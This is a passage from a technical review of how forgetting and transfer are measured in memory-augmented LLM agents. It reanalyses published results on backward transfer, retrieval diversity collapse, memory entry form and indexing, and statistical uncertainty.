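Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's formula gives −3.12 percentage points for the same matrix. Readers who compare the −7.04 with a figure in percentage points from another paper will think Synapse forgot more than twice as much as it did.

Dividing by the initial score also changes which losses look serious. Webshop and Miniwob++ both fell by about 2 points, but Webshop's relative loss is more than twice as large because its initial score was lower. Dividing can even reverse a comparison between methods. AutoSkill, which distils skills from successful attempts, has a relative backward transfer of −8.54% in the same experiment, worse than Synapse's. But from its scores I calculate a mean change of about −1.95 points, which is better than Synapse's.

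 Nearly all of AutoSkill's relative loss comes from ALFWorld, where its score dropped from about 20% to 7%.

Both scales are valid, but they treat the whole score as something the agent learned. On APIBank, for example, the agent scored 45.42% after practising the task, but it would have scored 44.27% with no memory. When its score later fell to 36.64%, it lost the roughly one point that memory had added and almost eight more that hadn't come from memory. Entries from other tasks probably misled the model on problems it could have solved unaided, so "forgetting" doesn't describe this loss well. The same is probably true of τ-bench, HotpotQA and ToolQA, where stored experience hadn't helped even at the start. These four tasks account for about two thirds of the total drop in points.

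Comparing only the endpoints also misses changes in between. ALFWorld's score rose from 48.51% to 50.75% after the agent practised ScienceWorld, fell to 41.79% after the two tool-use tasks and to 40.30% after the two web-search tasks, recovered to 45.52% after the database tasks, and ended at 44.78%. Its backward transfer is −3.73 points at the end of the sequence, but would have been −8.21 if the experiment had stopped after Webshop, when the score was 40.30%. Measured from the peak of 50.75%, the final loss is 5.97 points. ScienceWorld's backward transfer is exactly zero, although its score reached 38.13% during the sequence.

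The recovery is hard to explain by retrieval alone, since adding new entries doesn't normally move an old one back into the top k. Either the agent learned something about household chores from the database tasks, which seems unlikely, or much of the recovery is chance. The recovery amounts to seven of ALFWorld's 134 test problems.

### When every problem is its own task

The matrix needs tasks with a beginning and an end. Many agents instead get a mixed stream of single problems, and there is no moment at which "task 3" is over. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, adapt the measures to this case in a framework called SeqMem-Eval. They treat each problem $x_\tau$ as its own task and score it 1 or 0. Backward transfer then depends on a horizon t, the number of memory updates between the first test and the second:

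$$\text{BWT}(t) = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T-t}\left[\text{Acc}(x_\tau; M_{\tau+t}) - \text{Acc}(x_\tau; M_\tau)\right]$$

They call the special case BWT(1) immediate validity. Their measure of forgetting, F(t), again starts from the best score so far. Write $a_\tau(s)$ for the agent's score on problem $x_\tau$ when it retrieves from the pool as it stands s updates later. F(t) is then the average, over the same T − t problems, of

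$$\max_{0 \le s \le t} a_\tau(s) - a_\tau(t)$$

Unlike Chaudhry's version, F(t) can't be negative, because the window for the maximum includes the final test.

The meaning of BWT(t) depends on whether $M_\tau$ is the pool before or after the agent writes down its experience of $x_\tau$, and the paper is inconsistent about this. The sentence below the formula describes $M_\tau$ as the state after processing the problem, but in the set-up the agent answers $x_\tau$ using $M_\tau$ and only then updates the pool to $M_{\tau+1}$. The paper also describes immediate validity as a test of whether writing down an experience helps with that same problem, which makes sense only if the baseline comes before the write. So $M_\tau$ is almost certainly the pool before the write.

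This makes BWT(t) a different quantity from the backward transfer of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, whose baseline comes after the learner has practised the task. It is the sum of two effects:

$$\underbrace{\text{Acc}(x_\tau; M_{\tau+1}) - \text{Acc}(x_\tau; M_\tau)}_{\text{the problem's own experience}} + \underbrace{\text{Acc}(x_\tau; M_{\tau+t}) - \text{Acc}(x_\tau; M_{\tau+1})}_{\text{later experience}}$$

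Suppose BWT(1) is +10 points and BWT(50) is +4. The agent gained 10 points from writing down its own attempts, and the next 49 updates reduced that gain by about 6. BWT(50) alone would look like mild positive backward transfer. Subtracting BWT(1) from BWT(t) gives a rough estimate of the effect of later experience.

The estimate is rough for two reasons. First, BWT(1) averages over nearly the whole stream, while BWT(t) covers only the first T − t problems. In a stream of 140 ALFWorld problems, BWT(100) covers only the first 40. It is better to compute both terms on the same problems. Second, some systems delay some writes to memory. The versions of ExpeL that Dong and colleagues tested revise their list of insights after every eight successes, so the benefit of an attempt may appear several updates later and be mistaken for an effect of other problems.

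In the second test, SeqMem-Eval gives the agent the same problem again, and by then the pool may contain a worked solution. Hu and colleagues instead use new problems from the same family. An agent that can only look up old answers could therefore do well on SeqMem-Eval but gain nothing on Hu and colleagues' test.

Random variation can raise F(t) even when the agent has forgotten nothing. If an agent solves a problem half the time whatever is in its pool, there is a 25% chance that it passed a single earlier test and fails now. With four earlier tests, there is a 47% chance that it passed at least one and fails now. Measured forgetting therefore rises with the number of earlier tests, while BWT would average zero. Such variation is likely in practice, since Dong and colleagues ran their two models at sampling temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, where answers differ between runs. Interpreting a rising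 forgetting curve therefore requires a comparison curve from an agent whose pool stays the same.

The exact measure would also require a very large number of runs. One of their streams has 1,170 physics questions, and testing each on every later state of the pool would take about 685,000 runs. They therefore test at a few chosen horizons and take the maximum over those, which misses any success that appeared and disappeared between two horizons.

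### Why backward transfer is not enough

Here are four invented agents, with their scores on an old task.

| Agent | No memory | Just after learning | At the end | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never writes anything | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Learns a little | 40% | 50% | 48% | −2 |
| Learns a lot | 40% | 85% | 65% | −20 |
| Stores bad advice | 40% | 30% | 35% | +5 |

The agent that stores bad advice has the highest backward transfer, and the agent that learns a lot has the lowest. This order is almost exactly the reverse of their ranking by final task performance. An agent that learned nothing has nothing to forget, and an agent whose memory did harm from the start can get a positive score if its memory does less harm later.

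A learner can have better backward transfer than another and still be less accurate. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on 20 tasks of recognising rotated handwritten digits. When they gave each task its own small network, backward transfer was zero, because no task could affect another. Average accuracy after five passes over the data was 67%. Their method, which shares one network across tasks and keeps some old examples, had a backward transfer of −2 points and an accuracy of 89%. They advise using backward transfer to choose between models only when average accuracy is similar.

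For agents, a useful addition is the score without accumulated memory. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* defines the margin

$$\Delta P_t = P_{\text{stateful}}(t) - P_{\text{reset}}(t)$$

where the stateful agent keeps its pool and the reset agent takes the same test with its accumulated experience removed. One can measure this margin just after learning and again at the end, and divide the second by the first to get the share of the gain that the agent retained. The survey recommends reporting that share only if the first margin is positive, because otherwise the agent never learned anything that it could retain.

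In the Synapse example, with the no-memory scores standing in for the reset agent's, the margin on ALFWorld fell from 38.06 points to 34.33, so the agent kept 90% of its gain. It kept 96% on Miniwob++ and 71% on Webshop. On APIBank the margin fell from +1.15 to −7.63, so a percentage would be meaningless, and the agent would have done better with an empty pool. On this evidence, Synapse retained most of what it had learned on the tasks where memory clearly helped, which is a much better result than its backward transfer of −7.04 suggests.

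The retained share can also mislead. In the table, the agent that learns a little keeps 80% of its gain and the one that learns a lot keeps 56%, but the second is still far more useful. Describing what happened on an old task takes three numbers: the score without memory, the score just after learning, and the score at the end.

Even then, an average can hide two effects that cancel out. Hu and colleagues split each test set into problems that the agent solves without memory and problems that it doesn't. The retention rate (RR) is the success rate on the first group once the agent has a pool, and the new learning rate (NL) is the success rate on the second. They then look at how each rate changes when the pool also holds experience of another task:

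$$\Delta\text{RR} = \text{RR}(\varnothing \to X \to T) - \text{RR}(\varnothing \to T)$$

$$\Delta\text{NL} = \text{NL}(\varnothing \to X \to T) - \text{NL}(\varnothing \to T)$$

T is the task under test and X is the other task. With 54 problems in the first group and 46 in the second, a 5-point rise in RR and a 6-point fall in NL would leave the overall score almost unchanged. Some problems will be in the first group by luck, which lowers the retention rate below 100% even if memory does no harm. Since both terms of each difference use the same groups, most of the error from this should cancel.

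The split is only useful when both groups are large enough. Hu and colleagues don't report ΔNL in their main results for plain placing, where the second group had only five problems. Meng and colleagues make a more general point about room for improvement, or headroom. For models that learn by changing their weights, they measured headroom as the gain from ten times as much training data on the task itself. On a popular set of 15 language tasks, it was only about 2 points for a small model, so no method could have shown much forward transfer. The equivalent check for an agent is to measure how much a pool full of relevant experience improves the score before measuring how much of that improvement remains.

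### Controls

The reset agent is worth testing at every stage instead of once at the beginning. If a provider updates the model or a website changes its layout, both agents may get worse. This would appear as forgetting in backward transfer, but not in the margin between the two agents.

Resetting an agent's memory is slightly different from giving it no memory. ExpeL can start with a few hand-written demonstrations in its pool. A reset removes what it has accumulated but keeps the demonstrations, whereas a no-memory agent has neither. Comparing the agent with a reset copy therefore measures the effect of learning from experience, and comparing it with a no-memory agent measures the effect of the whole memory system.

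A positive margin still doesn't show that the memory system chooses well what to retrieve, since any additional text about past tasks might have helped. A full-history control puts as much of the record as fits into the prompt. If the agent with a pool does better than this control, selection helps. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* adds a control with a fixed collection of documents, which the agent can search but not extend, to test whether accumulating experience beats starting with a good reference library.

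Computation is the easiest factor to overlook. Memory systems often make extra model calls, and some give the agent several attempts. Dong and colleagues ran ExpeL on ALFWorld with one attempt per problem and with up to three, using the small model Qwen3-8B. The agent without memory solved 52.9% of the problems, ExpeL with one attempt 59.3%, and ExpeL with up to three attempts 79.3%. Most of the 26.4-point gain over the agent without memory came with the extra attempts. Some of that may be real learning, because ExpeL draws lessons from comparing failures with successes, but checking this would require testing a no-memory agent with up to three attempts. For the same reason, re-tests of old tasks should allow the same number of attempts each time, ideally one.

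### Repeated runs and task orders

Most changes in the Synapse table amount to only a few test problems. ALFWorld's drop of 3.73 points is five problems out of 134, and Miniwob++'s drop of 2.08 is one problem out of 48. Only APIBank's drop, 23 problems out of 262, clearly stands out.

A net loss of five problems is stronger evidence of a real decline when fewer results changed. If five problems went from pass to fail and none went the other way, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 6% of the time. If 20 went from pass to fail and 15 from fail to pass, chance would do so about half the time. The averages are the same in both cases, so it helps to publish results for each problem. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) similarly argues that, for image classifiers, a difference in accuracy doesn't distinguish real forgetting from simple confusion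 between similar classes, and proposes tracking how individual examples change instead.

Repeating a test on the same saved pool captures only part of the variation. The agent's attempts during practice also differ from run to run, so it writes different entries to the pool. Capturing this variation requires repeating the whole sequence from the beginning.

The Mem0 experiment shows how much this can matter. The agent answered the same 50 questions after 64, 128 and 256 training dialogues. Averaged over three random orders of the dialogues, its margin over the reset agent was +7.10 points, then −10.43, then −13.93. A second set of three runs had a larger limit on the size of the pool, but the pool never reached either limit, so the second set effectively repeated the first. The averages over all six runs were +3.18, −10.38 and −11.60, which implies that the second set began at about −0.7.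 The early benefit therefore appeared only in the first set, while the later harm appeared in both.

Task order is another, less random source of variation. In the Synapse sequence, ALFWorld came first, so every later task could affect performance on it, while Miniwob++ had only one task after it. A small loss on Miniwob++ may mean that the task is robust or just that it came late. With two tasks, one can run both orders, as Hu and colleagues did. Nine tasks have 362,880 possible orders, but nine of those orders are enough to put every task in every position once.

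The grouping of tasks also affects scores. *LifeMem* found that its own system averaged 44.1% at the end when related tasks arrived together and 39.6% when all the problems were shuffled, with the same model and material. In a shuffled stream, no task has a clear end, so there is no diagonal to compare with, and a measure like SeqMem-Eval's is needed. Dong and colleagues used a single fixed order for each of their main experiments because every new order means repeating the whole stream and all the re-tests. They say their results describe those particular streams and shouldn't be assumed to hold for other orders.

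Papers also need to describe what came between the two tests so that results from different streams can be compared. "After three more tasks" could mean 30 new entries or 3,000, and they could be about booking flights or washing bowls. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends reporting the number of intervening updates, how similar they are to the old material, and whether they conflict with it.

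## How the form and indexing of entries affect transfer and forgetting

Hu and colleagues ran one of the few controlled tests of what makes stored experience help or hurt after the task changes. They kept the model and the scoring formula fixed and varied what the agent stored, how finely it divided its entries and how often it retrieved. They concluded that insights carry over to new tasks more safely than trajectories, and that the indexing scheme with the strongest forward transfer also caused the most forgetting. The absolute scores, which readers can reconstruct from their tables, support part of the conclusion about insights but provide very little support for the trade-off between forward transfer and forgetting.

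### Two pairs of tasks

The agent ran on Qwen-Plus, a commercial model from Alibaba. In ALFWorld, it practised two tasks, placing an object and cleaning an object before placing it. BabyAI is a grid world of rooms, doors and coloured objects in which the agent follows short instructions. One BabyAI task mixes instructions to go to something, pick something up or open a door. In the other, the agent searches for an object that may be several rooms away. Queries vary in the mixed task but are nearly identical in the search task, which matters for retrieval.

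Of the two tasks in each environment, the easier one for an agent without memory is plain placing in ALFWorld and the mixed task in BabyAI. Hu and colleagues had the agent practise 200 problems of one task and then 200 of the other, in both orders, adding to the same pool throughout. They tested it on 100 held-out problems per task and averaged each score over two runs.

Hu and colleagues built the pool with ReMe, a memory module from Cao, Deng and colleagues' *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025). The published version retrieves with embeddings and, once the initial pool exists, adds lessons only from successful attempts. Hu and colleagues instead retrieved with BM25 and also allowed lessons from failed attempts.

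### Trajectories and insights

In the comparison of entry forms, each episode had a single entry with the task instruction in its key, and the retriever returned only the best match. Each entry held either the whole trajectory or about three insights distilled from it.

The table shows success rates in percent. The last column is the score after practising one task plus the published backward transfer. Forward transfer is "other task first" minus "this task only", and backward transfer is "other task afterwards" minus "this task only".

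| Task tested | Form | No memory | This task only | Other task first | Other task afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain placing | Trajectories | 95 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 92.5 |
| | Insights | 95 | 97.0 | 94.5 | 96.0 |
| Clean-and-place | Trajectories | 54 | 80.5 | 71.0 | 75.0 |
| | Insights | 54 | 65.5 | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| BabyAI mixed | Trajectories | 70 | 64.0 | 71.0 | 67.0 |
| | Insights | 70 | 65.5 | 73.0 | 65.5 |
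| BabyAI search | Trajectories | 49 | 53.5 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| | Insights | 49 | 46.0 | 55.0 | 49.5 |

When the agent moved from the easier task to the harder one, trajectories gave forward transfer of −9.5 points in ALFWorld and −7.5 in BabyAI, while insights gave +6.5 and +9.0. In the other direction, trajectories and insights gave similar results, with −0.5 and −2.5 in ALFWorld and +7.0 and +7.5 in BabyAI. Hu and colleagues suggest that experience of the harder task is less misleading, since an agent that follows a clean-and-place routine on a plain-placing problem washes the object unnecessarily but still delivers it. Plain placing also leaves almost no room to improve.

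The plain-placing trajectories did lasting harm. Soon after the switch to clean-and-place practice, the agent with these trajectories in its pool fell behind one that had started with an empty pool, and it never caught up in the 200 problems.

The BM25 formula probably explains why the retriever still returned plain-placing records when the pool also held 200 clean-and-place records. Once half of 400 entries contain "clean", that word has a weight of about 0.69, while a word that appears in 20 entries, such as the name of an object, has a weight of about 2.97. A record of putting a bowl in the fridge can therefore outrank a record of cleaning some other object, even though the agent needs to be reminded to clean.

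In another of their examples, the agent had to clean a cloth and put it in the bathtub basin. With trajectories, it took a hand towel to the sink, looked for soap, put the towel in the sink and picked it up again, but never issued the cleaning command. With insights, it read that the cleaning command had worked only after the agent reached the cleaning station. It then issued the command there and succeeded. Tasks that only require placing an object involve no cleaning, so this insight almost certainly came from practice on clean-and-place tasks. The example is therefore weak evidence about transfer between tasks, although it does show that a distilled lesson can be easier to use than a long record.

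### Which problems suffer

Hu and colleagues conclude that negative transfer is concentrated on the hard cases. An agent that held plain-placing trajectories as well as clean-and-place ones did 4.6 points better than an agent that had practised only clean-and-place on problems it could solve without memory, but 26.1 points worse on problems it could not. The corresponding differences in BabyAI were −2.0 and −12.7 points.

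Even with trajectories from both tasks in memory, the agent did better on the hard clean-and-place problems than it had without memory, when by definition it failed all 46. It solved 71 of the 100 problems overall, and at most 54 of those could have been easy, so it solved at least 17 of the hard ones (37%). Adding the plain-placing trajectories removed much of the benefit of the clean-and-place trajectories. That benefit was mostly on hard problems, so most of the loss had to be there too.

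Hu and colleagues report backward transfer only for the easy group, but it can be worked out for the hard group too. After later practice on plain placing, the agent's clean-and-place score on hard problems fell by about 15 points with trajectories and 13 with insights, while its score on easy problems rose slightly with both. When old experience became less useful, performance again suffered most on problems the model couldn't solve alone.

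### Which form was better in the end

In ALFWorld, the large difference in forward transfer comes almost entirely from the starting points. After practising both tasks in the order that favours insights, the agent scored 71.0% on clean-and-place with trajectories and 72.0% with insights. Transfer was negative for trajectories because their starting point was higher, at 80.5% against 65.5% for insights. Hu and colleagues draw the sound practical lesson that the best form of memory for one task may not keep its lead once tasks change. But both forms left the agent far above the 54% it reached without memory, and the figures don't show that trajectories were the worse choice.

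Insights have a clearer advantage over trajectories on BabyAI. On the search task, the agent ended at 55.0% with insights and 46.0% with trajectories, compared with 49% without memory.

Hu and colleagues also conclude that abstraction reduces forgetting. Their main evidence is that backward transfer on the search task, measured after later practice on the mixed task, was −4.0 points with trajectories and +3.5 with insights. However, both forms ended at 49.5%, close to the 49.0% scored by the agent without memory. Insights had first lowered the score to 46.0%, so their positive backward transfer was a recovery from that drop. Trajectories had first raised the score to 53.5%, then lost nearly all of that gain.

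On clean-and-place, where memory clearly helped, the agent's score fell 5.5 points with trajectories and 3.5 with insights. But it still ended higher with trajectories (75.0% against 62.0%) and kept more of its gain over no memory (79% against 70%). Trajectories are therefore the better choice here for solving old clean-and-place problems, despite their worse backward transfer.

### Whether detail is to blame

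Besides being more detailed than insights, trajectories are longer, may contain commands that no longer work, and reproduce failed attempts as readily as successful ones. Other experiments help separate these explanations.

In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ALFWorld agents ten retrieved trajectories at a time, all from successful episodes. The trajectories came from an older version of the set-up that used different command formats. With Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate fell from 72.4% without retrieved memory to 20.1% with it. After a program rewrote the outdated commands, changing 19 of 877 lines, the success rate rose to 82.1%. Cutting the original trajectories from about 15,400 tokens to 2,000 without fixing the commands raised the rate only to 23.1%. Fresh trajectories in the right format gave 79.9%, so the amount of detail did not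 cause the harm.

Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, come closer to Hu and colleagues' question. They divided ALFWorld's task types into an easy and a hard group and gave a small frozen model, Ministral 3-8B, four trajectories from a scripted expert. The model solved none of the hard tasks without memory, 7% with a pool of easy-task trajectories and 63% with a pool of hard-task ones. With both in the pool it solved 65%, so adding experience of easier tasks did no harm here. Their retriever used embeddings and returned four records instead of one, and the prompt could mark failed attempts. Any of these differences might explain the contrast with Hu and colleagues' result.

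Whether an agent stores its failures may matter a good deal. In Cao and colleagues' tests on a set of function-calling problems, a small model scored 40.3% without memory, 40.8% when the agent kept adding lessons from every attempt, and 44.3% when it added lessons only from successes. Hu and colleagues' agent stored both successes and failures, and a raw record of a failed episode gives the model a wrong procedure to copy.

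*Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also provides independent support for insights. It tested GPT-5-mini on six coding benchmarks, each time with a memory pool built from the other benchmarks. Given three attempts per problem, the model solved 52.3% without memory, 53.4% with trajectories, 53.8% with workflows, 54.6% with summaries and 56.0% with insights. These averages match those obtained by weighting each benchmark by its number of problems. If each benchmark counts equally, insights stay ahead at 57.8%, but trajectories drop slightly below no memory (52.9% against 53.4%).

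The failures with trajectories resemble the example of the unwashed bowl. In one case, the agent followed the commands in a trajectory from another benchmark, although they didn't suit the new problem, and ran into errors. In others, it applied file-writing habits from R to C++. But the comparison again doesn't isolate the effect of form, because the retriever matched trajectories by task description and the other kinds of entry by a short plan that the model wrote for the task. Among insights, the most general ones beat the most task-specific ones by only 1.1 points.

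Even a relevant record can fail to help an agent. In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) bypassed retrieval and gave a coding agent the labelled related trajectory for each of 99 bugs. The agent fixed 24 bugs with the full trajectory, 23 with a prose summary of it and 23 with no memory. It fixed 26 with a document that arranged the same experience under finding the fault, understanding it, fixing it and checking the fix. Three more bugs than with no memory could easily be luck in a single run, but there was a large difference in the share of file and function names from the supplied text that the agent went on to mention, which was 27% for the full trajectory, 46% for the summary and 65% for the structured document.

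Together, these results suggest that the risk comes from a mismatch between the stored procedure and the new task, and that trajectories are more prone to this mismatch because they record every step. When the steps still fit, the detail helps, as it did for Hu and colleagues' agent within a single task.

### Bundled and separate insights

In their other study, Hu and colleagues stored only insights and varied how the agent organised them. The bundled scheme, also used in the previous comparison, put about three insights from an episode in one entry. Under separate indexing, each insight became its own entry and the retriever returned the best three. Another variant kept the separate entries but queried the pool again every four steps. The table omits plain placing, where every score lay between 94.5% and 99%.

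| Task tested | Organisation | No memory | This task only | Other task first | Other task afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-and-place | Bundled | 54 | 65.5 | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| | Separate | 54 | 55.0 | 53.0 | 55.5 |
| | Separate, re-queried | 54 | 79.5 | 78.0 | 74.5 |
| BabyAI mixed | Bundled | 70 | 65.5 | 73.0 | 65.5 |
| | Separate | 70 | 75.5 | 74.5 | 65.5 |
| | Separate, re-queried | 70 | 70.0 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
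| BabyAI search | Bundled | 49 | 46.0 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| | Separate | 49 | 32.0 | 47.0 | 36.0 |
| | Separate, re-queried | 49 | 48.0 | 45.5 | 48.5 |

Separate indexing helped on the mixed task, did almost nothing for clean-and-place and badly hurt the search task. Hu and colleagues attribute this to how varied the experience is. The mixed task yields lessons about different things, such as how to approach a door or when to turn back, so the agent benefits from being able to choose among them. Searches yield the same lesson in slightly different words, so storing them separately only creates duplicates. For clean-and-place, Hu and colleagues suggest that separate entries break up a strategy whose steps belong together.

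The scores with re-querying make that last explanation doubtful. With the same kind of separate entry, the agent scored 79.5% on clean-and-place when it could retrieve again during the episode. It could evidently use lessons stored separately, so it probably had trouble finding the right ones with a single query at the start.

The keys are a likely cause, because they changed along with the size of the entries. A bundle's key is the old task's instruction, which closely resembles a new instruction. A separate insight's key describes when to use it, for example after the agent has entered an empty room. An agent that has just read "put a clean egg on the side table" is not yet in any such situation, and BM25 can match only on shared words.

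Cao and colleagues got a different result with embeddings: descriptions of when to use an entry made the best keys, ahead of the original task description. Finer entries also raised the small model's score on the function-calling problems, from 43.0% with one lesson per trajectory to 44.5% with lessons about the trajectory's key points. Hu and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence about situation-based keys under BM25 than about small entries in general.

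The length of an entry doesn't reliably predict how easy it is to find either. Chen and colleagues compared how often different memory systems ranked the related past bug first. The rate was 25% for extracted facts of about 12 tokens, 38% for file chunks of about 246 tokens, and 67% for their structured documents, which were only slightly longer than the chunks at about 270 tokens. The systems also searched in different ways, so the form of the entries may not explain the whole difference.

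### Retrieval diversity collapse

In the search task, a large pool behaved like a tiny one. The pool held about 600 entries, from 200 episodes with about three insights each. Hu and colleagues recorded what the retriever returned for each task's test queries, which appear to number 80 per task.

| Task and organisation | Different entries returned | Queries with the same top entry | Score compared with no memory |
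|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, bundled | 54 in 80 retrievals | 10% | −4.5 points |
| Search, bundled | 44 in 80 retrievals | 6% | −3 points |
| Mixed, separate | 23 in 240 retrievals | 81% | +5.5 points |
| Search, separate | 13 in 240 retrievals | 88.5% | −17 points |

With separate indexing, 88.5% of search queries returned the same top entry, and all 240 retrievals together produced only 13 different entries, although the 44 bundles contained roughly 130 insights. Hu and colleagues call this retrieval diversity collapse. Inspecting only the pool would not reveal it, because the stored keys were highly varied. On a scale where 1 means no overlap in wording, the keys scored above 0.91 for diversity, while the retrieved text scored 0.38.

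The queries cause the collapse as much as the entries do. Search instructions differ mainly in the name of the object to find. If the keys describe rooms and doors and seldom name the object, the scores come from the words the queries share, so every query produces nearly the same ranking. The top-ranked entry then behaves like a hub, except that the queries that retrieve it are nearly identical.

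But collapse alone can't explain the 17-point loss, because the mixed task had almost the same concentration (81%) and its score rose. When one entry is retrieved nearly every time, the result depends heavily on whether its advice is good. On the search task the advice was apparently bad, and the agent received it on problem after problem.

### The trade-off in BabyAI

Hu and colleagues found both the highest forward transfer and the lowest backward transfer in their study when an agent with separate indexing learned the mixed task and then the search task. Forward transfer to the search task was +15.0 points, and backward transfer on the mixed task was −10.0. They interpret this as a stability-plasticity trade-off, because the design that adapted best to the new task also forgot the most about the old one. In their account, hundreds of near-identical search insights had diluted the pool,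 so queries about the mixed task retrieved those instead of the older entries.

The +15.0 is a real improvement, from 32% to 47%, but the agent still didn't adapt well to the new task, since it had reached 49% with no memory. Separate indexing had done so badly on the search task alone that experience of another task helped, perhaps by supplying entries that displaced unhelpful ones.

Separate indexing compares even less favourably with bundling. At the end of the same sequence, both schemes scored 65.5% on the old task, but bundling scored 55.0% on the new one and separate indexing only 47.0%, so separate indexing had no advantage on either task to offset its lower score. It had also lost an ability it had gained, since it had earlier scored 75.5% on the mixed task. This loss remains the clearest sign of forgetting in the study.

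Dilution could explain that loss, but it doesn't easily explain the result for the reverse order. When the agent learned the search task first and the mixed task second, its pool also ended up with entries from 200 problems of each kind. BM25 ignores the age of entries, so the search entries should have hidden the mixed-task entries just as much. Yet the agent scored 74.5% on the mixed task with that pool, compared with 65.5% with the pool from the original order.

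The two pools weren't identical, because what an agent retrieves while practising changes what it does and therefore what it writes. Search insights written by an agent that already had mixed-task experience may have competed more directly with the old entries. The published version of ReMe also discards new entries that closely resemble stored ones, and if that step was active, the order would have affected which entries were stored. Chance could also account for part of the nine points. In any case, the number of search entries in the pool can't be the whole explanation.

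Counting how many mixed-task entries the retriever returned before and after the search phase would help settle this. Hu and colleagues instead give examples of the repetitive search entries in the final pool, which show that many entries could have displaced the mixed-task ones in retrieval, but not how often they did.

ALFWorld does show a weaker trade-off, in which the designs that gained more also lost more later but still finished well ahead. Trajectories and re-queried insights raised the clean-and-place score by about 26 points over no memory and later lost about 5. Bundled insights gained 11.5 points and lost 3.5, and separate insights gained 1 and lost nothing.

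### Retrieving more often

Querying the pool again during an episode gave the best clean-and-place scores of any way of organising insights, whichever task came first. In one episode that shows why this might help, the agent had to clean an egg and put it on a side table. It retrieved guidance for the cleaning stage, which was to go to the sink first because cleaning works only there. The agent did so, cleaned the egg and finished the task.

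Hu and colleagues propose that re-querying helps when a task has distinct phases and adds noise when the agent does the same thing throughout. The BabyAI results are consistent with this. Forward transfer was +7.5 points to the mixed task, where the agent navigates and then handles an object or door, and −2.5 points to the search task. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because re-querying made no difference on the mixed task alone (70.0%, the same as without memory).

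Every scheme returned about three insights per retrieval, but some retrieved more often than others. In a 20-step episode, an agent that queries every four steps retrieves about five times and can see up to 15 insights, while the others see about three. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the number of insights it reads rather than their timing.

Ferraz and colleagues' experiment suggests that the safety of frequent retrieval depends on the quality of the pool. They compared retrieving once with retrieving at every step and replacing the old records each time. On hard ALFWorld tasks with four records, retrieving at every step raised success from 62.8% to 65.6% when the pool held only hard-task trajectories. Adding easy-task trajectories to the pool did no harm with a single retrieval, where success was 65.0%, but retrieving at every step from this mixed pool lowered success to 55.7%.

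They suggest that constantly replacing the examples removes those on which the agent based its earlier actions and makes it sensitive to each new and possibly irrelevant set. Their two methods also used different keys (task descriptions for a single retrieval, trajectories for repeated ones), so timing may not be the only cause. The mixed pool is the relevant case for an agent that learns tasks in sequence, and in that case Hu and colleagues' agent, which re-queried every four steps, lost far less.

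Chen and colleagues used a more selective approach, in which the agent read a short document at the start of each bug and received the detailed record of the old fix only after one of its own checks had failed. The record disappeared after one step. Over three runs, the agent fixed 27.6% of bugs this way, 25.3% when it got the record at its first edit, and 24.9% when the record stayed in view. It fixed 26.9% without seeing the record, and none of these differences is statistically significant.

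### How firm the numbers are

Two runs of 100 problems give 200 attempts per score. If each attempt were independent, the standard error of a difference between two scores would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{200} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{200}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. This comes to 4 to 5 points for most of the comparisons here and about 2 for plain placing. A difference needs to be roughly twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

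By that standard, the contrast between trajectories and insights in the easy-to-hard direction is fairly solid. The gap in forward transfer is about 16 points in each environment, in the same direction, with a standard error of 6 to 7. The 13-point lead of trajectories on old clean-and-place problems and the +15.0 for separate indexing are also hard to attribute to chance.

Only one of the study's 16 backward effects, the −10.0, is larger than 1.5 standard errors. It is about 2.2 standard errors from zero, and if none of the 16 effects were real, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one that large. It probably reflects some real forgetting, but the amount is very uncertain. The other 15 effects, between −5.5 and +4.0, can't show which design forgets less.

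The formula may overstate the error, because all the conditions used the same test problems, and an agent solves some of them every time and others never. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) measured this for a small coding agent on 128 tasks. In eight runs, the agent failed 83 tasks every time and solved 10 every time. The actual variation between repeats was 1.0 point, compared with 1.75 points from the independence formula.

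However, each of Hu and colleagues' runs also built a new pool, which matters most after a collapse, when nearly nine in ten queries return the same top entry. The 100 test problems then in effect test only a few entries, and two runs sample only two such sets of entries. The 32% on the search task could have been quite different with another top entry.

Studies of repeated runs also give reason for caution about small effects. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that detecting a 2-point gain on 500 coding tasks takes about nine runs. Scaling that calculation to two runs of 100 problems puts the smallest reliably detectable difference between 9 and 10 points.

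Forward and backward transfer also both subtract the same score, the one after practising a single task, so an error in that score shifts both in the same direction. If the 75.5% for separate indexing on the mixed task was high by chance, it would make both the backward transfer of −10.0 and the forward transfer of −1.0 look worse than they are. Likewise, if the 32% on the search task was low by chance, it would inflate both the backward transfer of +15.0 and the forward transfer of +4.0.

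Some of the published figures disagree. The backward transfer of bundled insights on the search task is +3.5 in one table and +3.0 in another, a difference that matters little. A chart shows bundled insights scoring 10 points above no memory on the search task alone, but the score tables show them 3 points below. If the chart were right, the starting score would be 59% instead of 46%, and the forward transfer would be −4 instead of +9.0. The tables are probably correct, because another chart in the paper also shows 46%. The paper also gives a figure of 88.5% for queries with the same top entry, but in the accompanying example the most common top entry was returned for only 82 of 200 queries, or 41%. Both figures indicate heavy repetition, but to very different degrees.

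None of the comparisons tests different retrieval methods on the same pool. Hu and colleagues point out that a re-querying agent, which retrieves more often, behaves differently during practice and so stores different insights. That agent's 79.5% on clean-and-place may come from better retrieval during the test, better entries written beforehand, or both. Testing agents with and without re-querying on each saved pool would separate the two effects.

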